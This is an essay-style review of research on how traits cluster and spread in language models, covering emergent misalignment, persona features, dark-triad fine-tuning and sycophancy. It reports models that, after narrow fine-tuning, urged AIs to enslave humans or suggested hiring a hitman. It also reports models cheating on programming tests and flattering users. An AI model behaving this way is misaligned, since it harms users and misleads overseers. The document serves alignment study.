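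Hsu and colleagues also compared activations with the students' correlations, much as Geng and colleagues did with ratings of characters. The Mantel correlation reached 0.66 in the largest chatbot but never exceeded 0.14 in models that had only been pretrained. The pretrained models' low correlations may seem to conflict with the Gemma result because Hsu's method required a model to respond to a description of a person, which pretrained models may do badly, whereas Gemma only had to process finished text. In a second test, Hsu and colleagues found that pretrained models' activations did contain information about how the students would answer.

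Simulated people's answers also vary too little. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered 68 questions about work in place of Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation across one employee's answers was 0.79 for simulated employees and 1.19 for real ones. The best model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data. A simple statistical method that copied the spread and correlations of other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89.

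Low variation and high correlations can both result from always giving the best guess. Suppose that honesty and kindness correlate at 0.19, and a model is given only each person's honesty score. Its best guess for each person's kindness is then 0.19 times their honesty, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. These guesses vary only 19 per cent as much as real people's kindness, and they correlate perfectly with honesty. A model that always gave its best guess would therefore produce a population whose traits correlate far too strongly, even if it had learned the true correlation exactly. Hsu and colleagues took each model's most probable answer, so this could explain some of the exaggeration they found.

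Always taking a model's most likely answer can't explain all such results. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models a person's age, sex, race, education and politics and asked for opinions. For two of their three models, they drew each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were still 1.6 to 3.2 times as correlated as in real Americans. When they instead drew answers at random from the real frequencies within each party, the correlations were only about half as strong as in people. The models' answers therefore seem to tie a person's views too closely to their politics.

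Newer models do not necessarily do better. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had the strongest correlations, 4.6 times the human level, though it answered all the questions in one go, which may have encouraged consistency. Making the answers more random weakened the correlations, but then the same simulated person gave different answers when asked twice.

These were political opinions rather than traits, but a similar exaggeration appears in behaviour. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* that simulated people's willingness to share a false claim depended too strongly on whether they believed it. Real people sometimes share a story because it is funny or annoys the other side. Choi and colleagues suspect that the exaggeration comes partly from how the training text describes misinformation.

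### Differences between models

All these studies have one model play many people. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) instead treated 50 models as 50 individuals and gave each 45 psychological questionnaires. This is the closest equivalent to a study of actual covariation in people, although it relies on the models' self-reports.

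A single dimension accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models' scores. It ran from models that were more willing to agree with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, to models that gave more socially desirable answers, and it was not a general factor of good character. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained some models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human.

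Scores derived from the HEXACO questionnaire had an absolute correlation of 0.93 with this dimension. A difference between two chatbots' scores on such a questionnaire may therefore reflect how readily they claim to have feelings more than how honest or kind they are.

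## Narrow fine-tuning: which traits move together in language models

Scores from 50 chatbots can show which traits vary together across models, but a developer also needs to know what else changes when training alters one trait. The most direct way to find out is to fine-tune a model on narrow examples and then test it on something else.

### From insecure code to hiring a hitman

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. Nothing in the conversations mentioned the flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks.

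The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what someone fed up with her husband should do. A second model graded the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers called for AIs to enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband.

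Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues infer that the spread depends on the assistant's apparent intent, rather than on the code alone.

They also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The latter complied but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harm. Complying with harmful requests and volunteering bad advice therefore did not increase together in these models, although both might seem to be signs of one bad character.

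The effect was stronger in more capable models, rising from nearly absent in weaker ones to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. It also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But that model replied to everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where insecure code and malice are hard to tell apart.

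The rate of misaligned answers also depends on format. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences containing many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model gave misaligned answers more often when a question more closely resembled the training examples. A rate such as 20 per cent therefore describes how a model answers a particular set of questions and is not a fixed property of the model.

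### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what narrow training changes inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a few "features" from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many have a recognisable meaning. The search went as follows:

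1. They measured how active 2.1 million features were on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these directions to the original model's activations, which is called steering, and checked whether the model became misaligned.
3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the misaligned models and checked whether they recovered.
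4. They read the web texts and chats in which those features were most active.

Ten features caused misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

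Several of the other features represented sarcasm or satire, and different features produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more false statements, while one of the sarcasm features did produce false statements. The mix of misconduct also differed between models trained on insecure code and models trained on bad advice. These differences are evidence against a single dimension of badness, which would have raised every kind of misconduct in fixed proportions.

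In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four smaller open models. Steering Google's Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced a misalignment rate of 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about fictional villains, domination and coercion. Such text may have taught models to link one kind of harm with others, but fine-tuning on it did not reliably bring out any such link. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6 per cent, and many answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Gemma 3 models fine-tuned on these reached a rate of 10.4 per cent with mostly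 coherent answers, compared with 4.0 per cent when the inspiration came from random documents.

The content therefore matters, but so does the form. Web pages are poor examples of how an assistant should answer, so the failure is weak evidence of what a model learns from them in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may lead the model to play the assistant as a character it already knows. If so, a short, well-formed example would work better than a long story.

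### Dark traits in people and models

The narrow behaviour in these experiments was something like writing bad code, which has no obvious place in a personality questionnaire. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (March 2026), Lulla, Collins and colleagues trained models on human traits instead. They first gave 318 people a short questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, along with tests of empathy, moral judgement, risk-taking and lying for money.

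They then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on older questionnaires, one trait at a time. The Machiavellianism set had 36 statements, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set 64. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements for its own models. Each example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with the darkest answer. Half of these answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

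The table shows how far the average scores rose above those of the original models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait trained | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Training any of the three traits raised the other two, often as much as it raised the trained trait. The models would show this pattern if they had something like the D factor, a disregard for other people's interests common to all three traits.

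Some more specific human patterns also reappeared in the models. In people, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism, and the first and third rows of the table look similar. Narcissistic people tended to read others' emotions better and tell more lies for gain. The narcissistic models also scored higher than the original models on reading emotions (4.16 against 3.62) and told more selfish lies (1.62 out of 3, against 1.03). But the human evidence on narcissism is weak, because when Lulla and colleagues used all their other measures to predict narcissism in new people, the predictions were less accurate than assuming everyone was average.

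Other patterns did not carry over:

- All the dark models had their highest score on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained.
- In people, taking pleasure in others' pain was most closely tied to psychopathy. In models, Machiavellian training increased it most.
- In people, willingness to harm someone for a greater good predicted Machiavellianism but neither of the other traits. In models, it rose from 50 per cent to between 68 and 71 per cent after training on any of the three.

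The models seem to have learned the general tendency better than the differences between the traits.

It is unclear how much of this is real spread. The test questionnaire shares no items with the training questionnaires, so the models did not just memorise answers, but two questionnaires about the same trait necessarily ask about much the same things. The training sets also overlap with one another. For example, the narcissism set has the model agree that "I find it easy to manipulate people", which is close to a definition of Machiavellianism. The psychopathy set overlaps with the researchers' later test of sympathy, because it has the model deny feeling sorry for homeless people or guilty about hurting others.

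A fairer test uses questions that the training items hardly touch. None of the narcissism items are about injuring anyone, but in dilemmas where harm served no greater good, the narcissistic models endorsed it 40 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the original models. This difference may partly reflect acting, because Lulla and colleagues included an instruction that the models simulated personality profiles for research.

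### Spread in the good direction

Good behaviour can spread as well. In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations in 12 fields, from law to engineering, that called for 15 good traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Such conversations made up 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning, which is fine-tuning based on scores given to the model's own answers.

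This model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and clearly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Another version, trained only on conversations about health, still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 14 to 40 per cent.

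Rewarding the good traits improved the model on seven of ten tests. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not clearly improve on any of the ten, so the conversations alone were not enough. The model rewarded for good traits also refused more requests, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only cases in which neither it nor the comparison model had refused.

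This is strong evidence that the effects of training spread from one field to another, but weaker evidence that they spread from one trait to another. The training rewarded many traits at once, so it can't show that training honesty also increases fairness. Testing that would require training honesty alone and measuring the other traits, as Hunter and colleagues did in their spillover experiments.

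Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured how alignment scores correlate across existing OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was 0.11, about half of what Hartshorne and May found between two tests of children's honesty. The main dimension accounted for 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Good behaviours were only weakly correlated across models, even though one course of training improved most of them. Predictions of the training's effect based on these correlations would probably have been too low.

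Smaller experiments gave similar results. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had become misaligned through insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Using 120 correct answers about health instead reduced the score to 0.5 per cent. When Lulla and colleagues reversed all the answers in their questionnaires, the models' average dark-trait score fell from 2.73 to 1.89. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite work by Kutasov and others, in which documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved a model's conduct in new situations more than demonstrations of it did.

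### What sort of character would do this?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one possible explanation for spread in both directions. In this model, training the assistant on an act makes it more like the sort of character who would do it.

The rule for updating beliefs on evidence shows how this could work:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a malicious character gives the answer / chance that a helpful one does)

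Suppose a malicious programmer puts a flaw in half of their programs and a helpful one does so by mistake in 1 in 100. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50. Even if those odds start at one in a million, four flawed programs raise them to about six to one, because 50⁴ is 6.25 million. If the user asks for a flawed program, both programmers will write one, so the odds don't change. This is why the insecure code should have no broad effect when the user requests it.

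These numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not calculate odds. By this calculation, malice should be practically certain after 6,000 examples, yet four fifths of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned. Other characters fit the same examples, such as a sarcastic assistant or a kind one who is bad at security. The persona selection model does not specify how likely each character is before fine-tuning, so it predicts the direction of a model's change better than its size.

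Narrow fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to morality. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century on other subjects too, such as by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Marks and colleagues mention that such a model may also give the number of American states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

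Using old bird names and admiring the telegraph go together only because the people who wrote the old names lived in the 19th century. No gene makes a person do both, and no childhood experience has given anyone alive today this combination. A language model can therefore learn a link between behaviours from text without any of the biological causes that link traits in people. It can also learn links that would be useless for predicting how a living person behaves.

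### Making and breaking links by training

If traits are linked because of what a training example implies about a character, changing the implication should change the link. Developers already use this idea in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that producing it no longer suggests bad character. They then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

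A small experiment in 2026 created a link between misalignment and a love of owls, which no text about people connects, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researcher first trained an add-on, a small set of extra parameters that made the model misaligned whenever it was attached. The researcher then froze the add-on and trained the underlying model to express a love of owls when the add-on was attached and to answer normally when it was not. After the add-on was discarded, new fine-tuning on bad financial advice made the model name the owl as its favourite animal about 92 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on two other kinds of harmful advice, which the owl training had not included, produced the same answer 64 and 74 per cent of the time.

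The same approach could weaken an existing link. The researcher attached add-ons trained on bad medical advice, and trained the model underneath to go on answering unrelated questions as the original would. After five rounds, with a fresh add-on each time, new fine-tuning on harmful advice had these effects:

| New fine-tuning data | Bad answers in the same field | Misaligned answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
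| Medical advice | 56% before, 46% after | 26% before, 11% after |
| Financial advice | 90% before, 92% after | 51% before, 26% after |
| Sports advice | 90% before, 91% after | 22% before, 9% after |

The model learned to give bad financial and sports advice as readily as before, but the spread to other subjects fell by half or more. This shows that a link between traits can be weakened without removing either trait, at least in one small model. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on larger ones.

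*Persona Cartography* describes another way to handle traits separately. The researchers trained the Big Five traits into models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then strengthened, reversed and combined the traits by simple arithmetic on the parameter changes. Ordinary training may also affect the links between traits. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a general misalignment score worsened by 0.36 in a model without reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the one trained on good traits. The second model had also had much more training overall, which may explain part of the difference.

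### A villain, or a loss of character?

The accounts so far assume that a misaligned model plays a coherent but bad character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente propose instead that fine-tuning on insecure code damages a model's ability to play characters at all. They had four large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing various characters. They measured how much each model's answers differed between characters and how consistent they were when it played the same character again.

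After fine-tuning on insecure code, the differences between characters grew by 55 per cent on average, beyond the range of 13 other leading models, and consistency fell by 65 per cent. Fine-tuning on secure code barely changed the differences between characters and reduced consistency by less. When the insecure-code models answered without being assigned a character, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The original models did not answer this way even when told to play toxic characters, which is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply selects a villainous character.

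But a loss of character would not explain why a model trained on the bird names gives answers that suit one particular century. It also fits poorly with how quickly misaligned models recover, since 120 examples of secure code seem too few to rebuild a lost ability. However, Wang and colleagues counted only misaligned answers and did not test whether the recovered model could keep its characters apart. Fine-tuning on insecure code could both push a model towards playing a villain and make it worse at doing so. That would also fit a model that gives malicious answers to some questions and ordinary ones to the rest.

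## Does a different cause undercut the expectation of similar clusters

Narrow fine-tuning can shift many of a language model's behaviours at once, although the model has no genes, parents or childhood. If human traits cluster because of these, any resemblance between human clusters and the model's shifts might be a coincidence. Whether it is depends on why one expected a resemblance.

### What each human cause needs

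Most causes of trait clusters in humans and animals require something that model training lacks, but nearly all of them have effects that people can see and write about.

| Cause of the cluster | What it needs | Does model training have it? | Would the result show in text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes that affect several traits | Individuals who inherit different variants | No, though parameters can also affect several behaviours | Yes, where people notice that the traits go together |
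| Partners who match on different traits | Mate choice, and children who inherit from both parents | No | Hardly for honesty and kindness, because the effect is probably small |
| Selection for certain combinations, as in sticklebacks | Heritable behaviour, and better survival for some combinations | Partly, since developers keep some versions of a model and drop others | Yes for people, seldom for fish |
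| A slow life strategy | A limited lifespan, and a trade-off between reproducing now and later | No | Yes, in stories about prudent and reckless people |
| Choice of partners by character | Repeated dealings, observers who generalise, and freedom to leave | Partly, since users and developers choose between models | Yes, in gossip, references and fiction |
| One disposition to consider others | Individuals who differ in how much weight they give to others' interests | Possibly, if training instils such a disposition | Yes |
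| A developmental cascade | Traits that develop over time, usually among people who react to them | Not in pretraining, partly in reinforcement learning | Yes, in biographies and court reports |
| Early deprivation | Individuals with very different early experiences | Hardly, since many models learn from similar text | Yes, in accounts of neglected children |

Pretraining has no counterpart to a cascade such as a teacher losing patience with an impulsive child, because the text stays the same whatever the model does. In reinforcement learning, however, an early habit can affect which answers the model tries, and so what it learns from their scores.

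### Four reasons to expect similar clusters

Someone could expect human-like clusters in language models for any of these reasons:

1. The same causes act on people and models, so they have the same effects.
2. Text records which human traits go together, whatever the reason, and models learn from text.
3. Honesty, fairness and reliability are more useful together, so any capable system that has to cooperate will acquire them together.
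4. A model uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so training that changes one behaviour also changes others, much as one gene can affect several traits.

The difference in causes refutes the argument that language models should have similar clusters because the same causes are at work. It doesn't affect the arguments from text, cooperation and shared parameters, because none of them assumes that models inherit genes or grow up, but each still needs its own evidence.

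### Learned values and inherited drives

One way to defend the same-cause argument is to point out that people and models both learn. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, the view that human values are mostly learned responses to particular situations, shaped by fairly simple innate rewards. They argue that genes can't directly encode a fear of death, because the concept of death doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. If people learn to be kind from simple rewards, developers might be able to train kindness into a model in a similar way.

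In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He points out that every psychological trait whose differences researchers can measure reliably is partly heritable. Heritability also often rises between birth and adulthood, whereas he thinks shard theory implies it should fall as experience has more influence. Genes also influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex, which shard theory takes to be mostly unwired at first.

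Pope replied that he would guess genes explain about half of the variation in a trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes influence values, and it doesn't predict any particular heritability. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain inspired much of shard theory, explained how learning could increase heritability. Suppose Alice's innate rewards predispose her to like authoritarian ideas, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. As an adult she meets more people, reads more, and comes across authoritarian arguments that appeal to her. Her genes now affect her politics more, even though she learned all of the arguments from other people.

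These replies seem right that heritability can't show whether genes wire in a value or only make it rewarding to learn. But Miller's evidence still counts against the rescue. If people with slightly different innate rewards can end up with different values in the same culture, a model that learns from very different rewards could end up with values much further from human ones.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes proposes that an innate reward he calls Approval Reward is behind much of human kindness. People feel good when a friend pays attention to them and seems pleased, and their brains give the same reward when they only imagine what the friend would think. This would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes doubts that a developer could get the same result by secretly pressing a reward button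 whenever a robot follows a rule. He thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, which is closer to how a sociopath behaves.

*Niceness is unnatural* makes a similar point about empathy, which it traces to quirks of the human mind. It adds that an unfamiliar mind could also go wrong in unfamiliar ways. People know that power corrupts and can guard against it, but they wouldn't know what corrupts an AI. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* takes the opposite view. It holds that people constantly simulate what others want, and that acting on the simulation often feels good, even when it helps a stranger. On this view, an AI that could simulate human preferences would already have most of what it needs to want to fulfil them. That may be true, but a con man also simulates what his victims want, so whatever the AI still lacks could be essential.

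Byrnes grants that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn by imitating people who have it, though he takes no side on whether this would last as they become more capable. So a model can copy behaviour that a drive produced in people without having the drive itself. The open question is how much of the human pattern it learns from text.

### From human causes to text to model

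The argument from text is a chain:

causes in people → correlated traits → text → model

A model has no access to the first two links except through the third. In terms of probability,

P(model | text, causes in people) = P(model | text)

which means that once we know the text, knowing the causes behind it doesn't help us predict the model. "Text" here has to include the examples and ratings that developers use in fine-tuning, since those also come largely from people.

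Honesty and kindness might correlate because some genes affect both, or because parents who teach their children one also teach them the other. If the correlation were equally strong and people wrote the same text in either case, developers who trained the same kind of model on that text in the same way would get the same model, apart from random variation in training. No test of the models could then show which cause was responsible, although a twin study could.

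In reality the text in the two worlds would differ a little. Scientists would publish different twin studies. People also write about what happens when someone changes, so if teaching children honesty made them kinder, parents would eventually write about it. So the cause of a human cluster can still affect a model, but only by changing what people write.

The argument is weakest at the steps from human traits to text and from text to a model's behavior. Writers may not notice a weak correlation, or may exaggerate it. A model may fail to learn what the text contains, or may learn it and not act on it. These failures could happen whether the human correlation came from genes, upbringing or anything else.

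### Discovering honesty and training it

Even a model that learned human trait correlations perfectly would have learned only which traits go together across people. A developer wants to know whether changing one trait will change another, and in people that depends heavily on why the traits are correlated.

Suppose honesty and kindness correlate at 0.3, and a good upbringing is the only reason. With everything in standard deviations,

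honesty = √0.3 × upbringing + other influences

kindness = √0.3 × upbringing + other influences

where the other influences on the two traits are unrelated. If a stranger turns out to be one standard deviation more honest than average, they probably had a better upbringing than most, and our best guess about their kindness rises by 0.3. But suppose an adult takes a course that makes them one standard deviation more honest. The course can't change their upbringing, so they become no kinder.

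A model may not behave like the adult on the course, because it has no fixed upbringing that keeps its kindness from changing. If training works like evidence about a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, then examples of honest answers make the assistant more like the honest people in the text, who are 0.3 standard deviations kinder than average.

| Case | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
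| We discover that a stranger is honest | Our estimate rises by 1 | Our estimate rises by 0.3 |
| An adult takes a course in honesty | Rises by 1 | No change |
| A model learns honesty as evidence about a character | Rises by 1 | Rises by 0.3 |
| A model learns honesty as a separate habit | Rises by 1 | No change |

Traits could change together more often in models than in people. A shared upbringing could be the reason a lesson in honesty also makes a model kinder, though it gives no reason to expect the same lesson to make an adult kinder. If the text exaggerated the correlation to 0.6, the model's kindness would rise by 0.6.

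By the same reasoning, a developer could lose the benefit by accident. Training models on insecure code had no broad effect when the user had asked for such code, because complying with a request is weak evidence of character. Training a model to be honest only when told to be might likewise do little to make it kinder.

Some evidence suggests that this account is too simple. It predicts that two traits that are equally easy to train should affect each other equally. But in the experiments by Hunter and colleagues, training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism far more than training for narcissism lowered honesty-humility. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning only as evidence for a predictor. In one of their tests, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and a plan to poison a city's water,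 which it avoids. The researchers had the model continue the user's message and say how the coin landed. It chose the side that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave both sides about an even chance.

A model that only predicted text would have no basis for predicting that a fair coin will land the way the assistant prefers. Either fine-tuning had changed more than how the model represents one character, or that character's preferences had affected the user's lines. The rise of 0.3 is therefore a useful benchmark, but it is a poor forecast for any particular pair of traits.

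### Does text record people, or beliefs about them?

Much of what people write about character is opinion. A novelist who makes every liar cruel records a belief about liars. Similarly, one chatbot's trait directions closely matched ratings of fictional characters, but those ratings reflect people's impressions. A model could therefore reproduce the trait clusters people believe in, even where these differ from how traits actually cluster in people.

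But a lot of text is itself behaviour. Someone who insults a stranger in one forum comment and refuses to admit a mistake in the next leaves a record of both, regardless of what anyone believes about rude people. A model that predicts such comments well has to learn how people act as well as how they describe one another.

There is good evidence that models learn this to some extent. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability models gave to each response. Among models that were only pretrained, newer generations predicted people's responses better.

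The models did much less well with differences between individuals. Binz and colleagues gave them each participant's age, sex and education and, where available, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This hardly changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A model that had learned how traits go together should be able to use such information, but no model could have gained much from it here, because even a trait that correlates 0.3 with a behaviour explains only 9 per cent of the variation in that behaviour, and single responses in an experiment are very noisy.

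The right human benchmark for a model is the correlation between traits in its training text, which may be stronger or weaker than the correlation in a personality survey. If a model's traits don't correlate as a survey would suggest, the model may have accurately learned a different pattern from the text.

### Would any good cooperator need linked virtues?

The argument from cooperation doesn't depend on human text. The envelope game applies to learning from rewards as well as to evolution, so an AI trained without any human text might still learn to be reliable in everything it does, because its partners would otherwise leave.

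The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that strong enough training might always produce certain tendencies, because they are useful for almost any goal. If so, developers couldn't change them much by choosing a different persona. But this supports a link only between traits that are useful. A system can win trust without caring about anyone, so the argument is stronger for reliability than for kindness.

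It also depends on who chooses. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes people's choice between AI agents as partner choice, and studies whether they prefer agents that seem warm as well as competent. Users can leave one chatbot for another, and developers can copy whatever made a chatbot popular. This is a kind of selection that, like imitation in the envelope game, doesn't require genes.

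Users may reward a pleasant manner even when it does them little good. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots and chose one to continue with. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The affirming chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 per cent, mainly because people felt that it understood them and was easy to talk to. In a separate three-week experiment, people who talked to the affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

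*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to believe that the sycophantic model was moral and had integrity. This is worse for the argument, because these observers generalised from answers to character, as partner choice requires, but took flattery for a sign of integrity.

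The demand for flattery seems to have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested an ordinary chatbot that was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They also sent the opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. These results are compatible with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, because people may prefer some affirmation to none without wanting more than chatbots already give. The experiments also covered different topics, as Ibrahim and colleagues asked about personal problems and Conlon and Schwardmann mostly about economic decisions.

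Choice by users is therefore only loosely like the partner choice that might have made people consistently good. The envelope game depends on the second player seeing whether the first one looks. Users see a model's answers to their own questions, but they rarely learn how it behaves when it could gain by cheating. Developers can test for this, so they can choose between versions of a model with better information. But developers are more like Belyaev choosing tame foxes than like hunters choosing a companion, because they select for whatever their tests measure.

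### Parameters that do two jobs

A simple calculation shows how shared parameters could link behaviours. Suppose a small change to each of a model's parameters affects honesty in proportion to a list of numbers a, and kindness in proportion to a list b. The most efficient way to raise honesty is to change each parameter in proportion to its entry in a. For every unit by which honesty rises, kindness then changes by

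(a · b) / (a · a)

where a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With three parameters, a = (3, 1, 0) and b = (0, 1, 1), training honesty raises kindness by 1/10 = 0.1 per unit. Training kindness raises honesty by 1/2 = 0.5 per unit. The links can thus be unequal, as they were for honesty-humility and narcissism, even though the same single parameter is responsible for both.

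Geneticists compute the effect correlation between two traits with much the same sum, but over genetic variants instead of parameters. Pleiotropy makes traits correlate across people because people carry different variants. In a model, however, training changes the shared parameters directly, so the sum describes how traits change together.

Marks and colleagues review evidence that models reuse their internal machinery in this way. Chen and colleagues found directions in models' activations for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and could produce each behaviour by adding its direction. Instructions and fine-tuning moved models along the same directions. The evil direction broke down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, so a model that moves along it gets some of each. Features that appear only after fine-tuning seem to be rare, and made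 up less than 1 per cent of the total in one study.

Shared parameters explain why a change in one trait spreads to others, but not why the linked traits should be the same ones that are linked in humans. A researcher was able to tie misalignment to a love of owls, and a model trained on something other than human text might link honesty with anything. We still need the training text to explain why a change spreads from manipulation to insults rather than to a love of owls.

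### What heavy reinforcement learning might change

Both the argument from text and the argument from shared parameters assume that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* accepts this for training by imitation. If a model has learned to write like rude Larry and like helpful Alice, imitation makes Larry's answers rarer, but the model can still write like him. With enough reinforcement learning, however, a model's written reasoning can become hard for people to read, and merely favoring Alice over Larry wouldn't cause that.

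*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* develops this worry, though it accepts that making a model's character bad in one way currently makes it bad in others. It argues that reinforcement learning can also teach a model routines that don't involve character, such as proposing an answer, writing "wait", proposing several others and picking the best. The character can still guide such a routine. For example, if a baby is between a friendly robot and the coffee machine, the robot won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea. But pretraining text contains no real superintelligent beings to imitate, so a model that became superintelligent through endless maths and programming problems would have to extrapolate. The essay expects such a model to end up with different values from a person who had grown wiser. One commenter replies that the motives developers had reinforced all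 along would mostly persist.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the model already has, because developers mostly train assistants to do things a helpful, knowledgeable person might do, and adapting an existing character is simpler than building something new. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates. They expect less reuse if developers train models for work with no human counterpart, such as directly running machinery in hundreds of factories. They had not found that models became less persona-like as reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning grew substantially in 2025, though this was an impression rather than a measurement.

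Binz and colleagues found that, in almost every comparison, a model predicted people's behaviour less well after fine-tuning than before. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training in reasoning. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These losses are in the direction the sceptics expect, but they are small, and many of the experiments were about things like recognising words or making decisions, so they don't show that human trait clusters are breaking up.

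*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models respond less to instructions to play a character after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers than after other kinds of fine-tuning. This result could support either side, because the models' behavior may have become less like that of human characters in general or more firmly fixed on one of them.

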